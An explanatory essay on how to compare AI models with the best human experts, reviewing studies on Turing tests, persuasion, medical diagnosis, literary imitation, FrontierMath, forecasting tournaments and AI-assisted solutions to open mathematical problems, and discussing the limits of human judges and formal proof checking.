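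Computer code shows how hard this is for people. Few programmers would succeed on the first attempt at writing 25 lines of nontrivial, working code in a blank file, with no notes, editing or backspace key. One wrong character can stop the whole program from working, and programmers can make up for other mistakes only by adapting all the code that follows. In 2023, GPT-4 could often write such a program straight through.

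Writing a conversation like this without corrections is impressive, but people have had little reason to learn to do it. They do speak without corrections. Two mathematicians at a blackboard improvise their conversation, and some rappers improvise whole battles. If the real conversation lasted ten minutes, the model was 30 times as fast as the speakers. It was more than 4,000 times as fast as an author who spent three eight-hour days on a written dialogue. The second figure is larger partly because the author wanted to produce something better than ordinary talk.

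A reasoning model may draft before it answers, planning the dialogue and trying out an argument that it then abandons. It still finishes in minutes, but it works more like someone writing a dialogue than like people speaking in one.

The best argument for taking speed seriously is that the model might be able to use the time it saves to write something better. A person who could write an expert-level dialogue in one go would probably write a better one with a week to revise it. If the same were true of the model, the dialogue it wrote in twenty seconds would understate its ability. But somebody has to test this by giving the model more time and showing the result to specialists, because a model that rewrites a dialogue a hundred times may only be changing the wording.

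### Mistakes that only an expert would notice

Fluent writing can also hide a lack of understanding. Suppose one of the mathematicians says a continuous function on the interval between 0 and 1 must reach a highest value, the other agrees, and they build the rest of their argument on it. The statement is true if the interval includes its endpoints, but without them the function *f*(*x*) = *x* gets ever closer to 1 and never reaches a highest value. Most readers would miss the mistake because the two experts are courteous and agree with each other.

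If one mathematician makes an error in a real conversation, the other will probably object, because two people know different things and make different mistakes. When one model writes both parts, a gap in its knowledge affects both characters, so the second may well agree with the first one's error. The argument then appears to have survived a second expert's criticism, even though no second expert was involved.

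A familiar subject also makes the task easier. Many textbooks explain why some infinite sets are larger than others, and a model can write a good dialogue by recombining their explanations. The specialist would learn more about the model's ability by joining the conversation and asking questions that no textbook answers.

### Passing for a person

The best-known test that lets a judge ask questions is the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 such games played by 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each game lasted up to five minutes. In some games, the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

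| Program | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

A score near 50 per cent means that interrogators could not tell the program from a person. That is evidence of equality at best, as is the specialist's verdict on the dialogue. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games, so in a literal sense it was better than people at seeming human.

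But seeming human has little to do with expertise. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some correctly picked the person because that person didn't know something any AI would know. A player who wrote two pages on infinite sets in twenty seconds would immediately be taken for a machine. The researchers delayed the programs' replies to make their timing more natural. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

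GPT-4.5 passes the weak standard because it did better than the average student or online worker at a task nobody trains for. The conditions favoured it, since Jones and Bergen had tried seven models and five prompts beforehand and kept the most successful, while the human players had no comparable preparation. Actors or people who had practised the game might have done better.

Longer games have given mixed results. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and a fixed limit of 15 minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that interrogators identified the players correctly in 41 per cent of the games with GPT-5 and 44 per cent of those with Llama, so both models still passed. Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one interrogator mistook the model for the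 person. They suggest that short limits may explain the earlier successes. However, they used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and GPT-4o did badly even in five-minute games, so the choice of model may explain their result as much as the lack of a time limit.

The successes extend beyond English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games in Finnish and gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with 3 games undecided. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

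### Out-arguing debate champions

Persuasion has a clearer winner, because researchers can measure how much each side changes people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with the effect of a chat about a non-political topic.

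| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
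| AI | – | Instructions to persuade with information | 12.9 |

The human side was unusually strong. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

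Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two of their four studies, which included everyone in the table except the canvassers. The best of these 275 people, a coached debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same studies. The AI therefore passes Cunningham's strong standard against everyone who took part. The group did not include experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, so the result doesn't prove that nobody alive could beat the AI.

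The researchers then separated the AI's speed from the quality of its arguments. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When they limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its arguments were about as good as a coached champion's, and it won by saying much more in the same time.

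The victory still counts, because somebody chatting with a stranger won't wait ten minutes for a long reply, which makes speed part of the skill in live conversation but not in writing a dialogue. The unrestricted AI's longer replies also contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when restricted, and persuaders who made more claims generally had more effect. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters made far fewer and still tied with the restricted AI. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five.

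The participants could not screen out false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A persuasive conversation, whether with a person or a model, can therefore be full of mistakes that only an expert would notice.

The human persuaders had generous pay and preparation, but the interface put them at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled pasting, so debaters couldn't use a file of prepared answers. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers who couldn't see or hear them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Letting a team of debaters paste from good notes would be a better test of whether the AI's lead depends on typing speed.

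The AI was also more persuasive than the human experts when real money was involved. Participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The changes in political opinion mostly faded too. Among participants who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

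### Consulting a doctor by text

In a medical conversation, judges can check the outcome against a correct diagnosis. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested AMIE, a Google system based on a language model, against 20 primary care physicians. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then graded the consultations, and the actors rated qualities such as empathy. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it scored better on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26.

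The researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations to find out where its advantage came from. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as the ones it made from its own consultations, and in both cases more accurate than the physicians'. So AMIE was about as good as the physicians at getting information from patients, and better at interpreting it.

The comparison with the average of 20 generalists supports the claim that AMIE meets the weak standard, but it doesn't show that AMIE could beat the best physician in the group, or a specialist. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* describes an earlier review of 83 studies in which AI models diagnosed about as accurately as non-expert physicians but were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts.

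The AMIE study's conditions favoured the AI. The physicians weren't used to interviewing patients by live text chat and had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated consultations. AMIE's replies were longer and more neatly organised, which may have made it look more attentive. Only ten scenarios involved patients with no new cause for concern, although most diagnostic work in primary care is ruling diseases out. In a separate simulation, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when patients had poor English. Tu and colleagues warn against treating their results as representative of ordinary practice.

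AMIE has no clear lead over physicians in two later studies with more demanding conditions. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* followed simulated patients over several visits and found AMIE's treatment plans no worse than the physicians'. AMIE's plans were more appropriate at the first visit, but the physicians caught up at later ones. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), set in a working clinic, AMIE's plans were similar to the physicians' in safety and appropriateness but needed improvement in practicality and cost. The physicians could read AMIE's conversation with the patient before making their own plans, so matching them on safety and appropriateness is a good result for AMIE.

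### Writing like a famous novelist

Literary writing is the closest of these cases to the mathematicians' dialogue, because judges see only the finished text. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models, including GPT-4o, wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of these authors, separately for each author.

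Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers acted as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 university-educated people acted as general readers. The table's figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

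| Readers and question | Chose the AI passage, models with a prompt only | Chose the AI passage, model retrained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Experts: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |

When the models were given only a prompt, experts clearly preferred the human writing, while general readers slightly preferred the models'. General readers also agreed much less about which passage was better written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Their preference for AI was therefore a small average tendency among people with very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a similar result from a New York Times quiz, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers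 preferred AI passages.

The experts preferred the human writers' passages to those of the prompted models, but retraining the models reversed that preference. The researchers attribute part of the change to clichés, which had counted against the prompted models and largely stopped doing so after retraining. The human writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit, so the models' speed gave them no advantage. In the persuasion study, by contrast, the AI's lead disappeared when it was held to human speed.

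The model beat trained writers on average, which meets only the weak standard. The study didn't compare it with the best of the 28, and none of the famous authors wrote a passage for the contest. The preparation was also unequal, because the writers received 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style, while the retrained model had learned from the author's complete works. Everyone worked from a detailed outline of the passage's events, so the contest didn't test who could invent a better story, and 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can sustain one.

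A specialist who prefers the model's dialogue on infinite sets might be judging what these readers judged, which is how well two pages read. She could find the mathematicians' voices perfect and still need an afternoon to check whether their proof is correct.

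## How do current models compare with the best people, and can the comparison be trusted?

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran a mathematics contest between people and a language model. About forty experts and exceptional undergraduates competed in eight teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions from FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. The teams could search the internet and write code but could not use AI. They competed against OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on FrontierMath.

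| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teams at the lower end | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Teams at the upper end | 6 | 26% |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% |

If we count each team as one person, o4-mini met Cunningham's weak standard, because it beat the average team. It failed the strong standard, because the best teams solved more problems. It also failed the super-strong standard, because the teams together solved every problem it solved and three more. Whether the model beat the mathematicians therefore depends on the standard.

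The differences are also small. With only 23 questions, chance could easily have moved o4-mini's score by 9 percentage points, enough to put it level with the weakest teams or ahead of the strongest.

Neither human figure is quite fair. The combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. The average score is probably too low, because no team had expertise in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimated that a fair figure would be between the two, at 20 to 30 per cent. When it adjusted for the different mix of difficulty in the full FrontierMath collection, the human range became 30 to 52 per cent. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37 per cent, when its actual score was 19, so Epoch had little confidence in the method.

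### FrontierMath since the contest

Models have since been tested on FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, whose problems can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 per cent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the tier, according to the Chinese news outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

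The 2025 contest used no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score to compare with Astra's. But the Tier 4 problems cover most of modern mathematics, and nobody is an expert in all of it. It is hard to imagine one person solving nearly all of them, so Astra very probably meets the strong standard on this test. Mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers, though, so Astra can't do better than the best person on each question, and a perfect score would only equal what those mathematicians know as a group.

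OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, so its models might have an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of one. The model solved 25 per cent of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

The benchmark's own answers were a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Earlier scores, including those from the contest, were based on the uncorrected problems, so some models or teams may have been marked wrong for correct answers.

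### Beating every human entrant

In forecasting, the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet when people and models make their predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than any AI model. It projected that AI would overtake ordinary Metaculus users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

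On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newspaper also mentions a July analysis in which the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records.

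The Cup winner met the strong standard within that tournament because it outscored every person who entered. Parity is a weaker result. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. They may have been equally good, or the test may have had too few questions to reveal a difference.

One tournament is limited evidence too. Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, came third in the spring Cup but outside the top five in the summer one, so placings change a good deal from season to season. Several AI systems enter each Cup, so AI has several chances of a lucky win. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with Preseen. The Cup is also open to anyone, so winning it doesn't prove that AI has overtaken Metaculus's panel of professionals.

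The systems also bet real money. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, had gained 6 per cent since June on a portfolio of $100,000 at Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. A return like that needs luck as well as skill, and we hear about it because it was exceptional. FutureSearch's modest gain on a larger sum is more credible evidence of ability, though it covers only a few months.

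Much of the AI's advantage comes from the amount of research it can do, just as the persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study won by making more claims in the same time. Telling the Future estimates that a model does as much research in half an hour as the piece's writer would in a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Developers can also test a system on a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again, but human forecasters can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened.

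### Problems that no person had solved

In 2023, Cunningham knew of no precise question that a language model could answer and no person could. Many open problems in mathematics have since become examples, and they test the super-strong standard directly.

The most transparent test uses problems from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds before his death in 1996. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 he considered important and difficult, all still unsolved in August 2026. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

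An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
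| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems on every attempt and never solved the other 63, most of which it tried two to five times. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. So the model clearly did better than any person on two problems, but no better than people had on the rest.

Choosing only problems that people had failed to solve fixes the human score at zero. This fairly tests whether a model can ever go beyond people, but it doesn't measure which of the two is better at mathematics overall. If a mathematician solved two of 68 problems chosen because Astra had failed them, we would not conclude that mathematicians were better overall.

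How hard people had tried to solve a problem also matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises this issue about earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Some of those problems had attracted little attention and were easy once somebody looked. One better-documented case is a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and failed several times to settle. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system solved it, although Brian had rated the problem only "moderately interesting".

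A claim that a model solved an open problem may also understate how close people already were to a solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten open problems, which an internal version of Astra found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The model still took the last step in both cases, but people had already made more progress than OpenAI first said.

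### What mathematicians have checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the model tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If these claims are right, the model fully solved about 230 problems, which is a remarkable number of new theorems, but it failed to fully solve about 94 per cent of the problems it tried.

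OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal in new mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

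About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, but these proofs don't always cover the manuscript's claims. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, counted about 38 of 290 cases in which the Lean code did not state the manuscript's main theorem (quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). One manuscript claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

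Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Correct theorems can still be unimportant, so a model could meet the super-strong standard with a thousand theorems that nobody wanted and still not be a great mathematician.

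The Erdős problems give some independent support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many of them come from OpenAI's release.

A much more famous problem was solved in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and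 several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and that proof also passed. Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, waits at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

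Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to solve this problem, so it had not been overlooked. Claude worked on it with Alpöge, who chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for the part that doesn't carry over. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof therefore shows that a mathematician with a model can do what no mathematician had done without one. Astra's Erdős solutions are much smaller achievements but better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because the model worked within Epoch's automated procedure.

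### What people still do better

Mathematicians are still better at explaining a proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's manuscripts as AI slop and told reporters that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen unproved statements from the Lean code.

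This is a weakness because mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere. But the quality varies. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at credited other mathematicians better than before.

The best human forecasters probably still lead on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters, though they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. Their view is an informed opinion, and they are preparing an experiment to test it.

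According to Telling the Future, AI forecasters can't always read web pages that anyone with a browser can read, and they sometimes miss connections that another forecaster would make. The trouble reading web pages is probably easy to fix. Missed connections may be harder to fix, but human forecasters miss them too.

People used to have a clearer advantage on long tasks. In 2025 Epoch AI cited evidence from machine learning tasks that AI performance levels off, while people keep improving with more time. Astra's two successes in the main Erdős test took 15 and 16 hours, so by 2026 the best models could make use of many hours.

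### Who the humans were

A score labelled "human" may come from very few people. Cunningham reports that in 2023 the best model got 84 per cent on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The human scores came from two people. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent, and a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40.

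Other human participants have little reason to try hard. Cunningham describes an experiment in which people were paid £2 for about 13 minutes of thinking up creative uses for everyday objects, such as a rope or a candle. GPT-4's ideas scored about one standard deviation above the average human idea. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared only each person's best idea. A professional inventor with a day to think might have done much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

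The FrontierMath contest had much stronger participants, but it gave them too little time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Each team had less than 12 minutes per question, or about 50 minutes if its members split up the questions. About 70 per cent of the questions were at research level, so most teams were bound to leave most of those unanswered. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The contest therefore compared what people and o4-mini could do in an afternoon. People would probably have scored much higher with a week.

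Participants received $150 each, or a share of a team prize of up to $1,000. They came mostly from around Boston, which has few specialists in analysis, a major branch of mathematics. Epoch partly made up for this by choosing questions that suited the experts who came. That was reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it removed one of the model's real advantages, some knowledge of every field.

The people in the Metaculus Cup had months, but they shared a prize of only $5,000, so a superforecaster with paying clients might reasonably spend little time on it. The persuasion study, which paid its debaters to prepare and to do well, is a better example to follow. But such studies are expensive, and researchers have to run a new one for each skill.

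### When people write the answer key

Before the current generation of models, many claims of superhuman performance came from tests of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined well-known tests such as SuperGLUE and SQuAD, on which models had overtaken the published human scores, and concluded that serious flaws in the tests made the comparison unreliable.

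One reason a model's lead over people can mislead is that people's opinions often decide which answers count as correct. Suppose a test asks whether comments are rude, and for each comment four people in five would choose the same label. The designers ask five people about each comment and treat the majority's answer as correct. That answer is the more popular label 94 per cent of the time, so a model that always picks the popular label scores 94 per cent. Another person, who picks it 80 per cent of the time, scores only 77. The model is 17 points ahead although it knows only which label most people would choose.

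Such a key can also hide superior ability. If the people who wrote it were wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, a model that was always right would score 95 per cent, and one that copied their mistakes would score 100. Cunningham points out that if people supply the correct labels, we wouldn't know when computers had overtaken us. FrontierMath contained errors even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems, so the difficulty isn't limited to matters of opinion or careless labelling.

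### Work above the judge's level

When a task has no answer key, people have to judge the work, and their judgments fail in a similar way. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines that researchers in 1970 had decided to test chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The grades would have ranked programs sensibly for decades, while the programs were weaker than the grandmasters. By the late 1990s the grades would have stopped working, because the best programs were beginning to find good moves that grandmasters would have marked as mistakes.

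Suppose a judge finds the best move in 80 per cent of positions and marks a player's move correct only if it matches his own. Suppose too that when he and a player are both wrong, they rarely choose the same move. A player who finds the best move 90 per cent of the time then scores about 72 per cent, and one who finds it 99 per cent of the time scores about 79. The second player makes a tenth as many mistakes but scores only 7 points higher. A player who copied the judge, errors included, would score 100 per cent and come first.

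Manheim raises a more worrying hypothetical case in medicine, where an AI system detects a cancer on a scan that no doctor could see. The doctors would record a false alarm, and the system's score would fall. The patient's later diagnosis could show that the system had been right, but only if somebody went back to check. If the system recommended an unfamiliar treatment, the doctors would probably reject it, and there would be no result to check.

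Tests with known answers don't solve this, because they have a top score. The models that won Olympiad gold in July 2025 solved five of the six problems. Once a model solves all six, it ties with any contestant who does the same, and the test can't show whether the model is slightly or much better. Manheim makes the same point about programming contests, where models now get perfect scores on the hardest tests that people take.

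Judges can usefully assess work above their own level if it comes in steps they can follow. Many people can check a proof they could never have found. But this depends on how long and clear the proof is. Alpöge has a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and he admits that his own account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

### Checks that don't need a judge

A proof checker removes the need for anyone to follow the argument. Lean's checker has a small core, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from basic logical rules. Having one program check another isn't circular here, because Lean is very different from a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out this difference: Lean applies fixed rules and doesn't estimate anything. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in different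 languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers used on that proof come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

Lean confirms that code proves the statement written in it, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Its model had spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may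 have found two different proofs.

A dispute over physics shows how much can depend on the exact statement being proved. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. Five physicists whom OpenAI had brought together accepted this on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. If so, the claim about the prize problem could be misleading even if the code is correct.

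Writing proofs in Lean is also laborious. For one Erdős problem, an 18-page written proof became 1.2 million lines of code, because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model can therefore make a discovery and still fail a test that requires a Lean proof. Most people also have to take the checker's result on trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he has not convinced himself by studying them.

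Outside mathematics, real outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a patient recovers, can partly serve the same purpose. But outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and they may show only part of the difference. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey the speed limit, so we can't tell from their record whether they would still be safer at speeds no person could manage.

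Chess programs can be ranked without an expert judge because they can play each other. Nobody has to understand a program's moves to see that it wins, and ratings can keep rising long after programs have surpassed every human player. Persuasion can be measured in much the same way. But most work has no opponent. Someone has to decide which of two translations or treatment plans is better, so the result depends on the judge.

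Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other can reveal errors before the outcome is known, and without another forecaster for comparison. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and puts the chance of a stock market crash at 10 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if it loses. The overall chance of a crash must then be 15 per cent. If the forecaster says 25 per cent, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Such checks are especially useful for conditional forecasts like these, because one of the two conditions will never occur, so the forecast that depends on it can never be scored. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply the rules of probability, so these checks can catch real errors.

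Consistency checks can't show that a forecaster is accurate. An astrologer could give probabilities that are perfectly consistent with each other but unrelated to what happens. If a model and a superforecaster both pass every check, we still don't know which to believe when they disagree.
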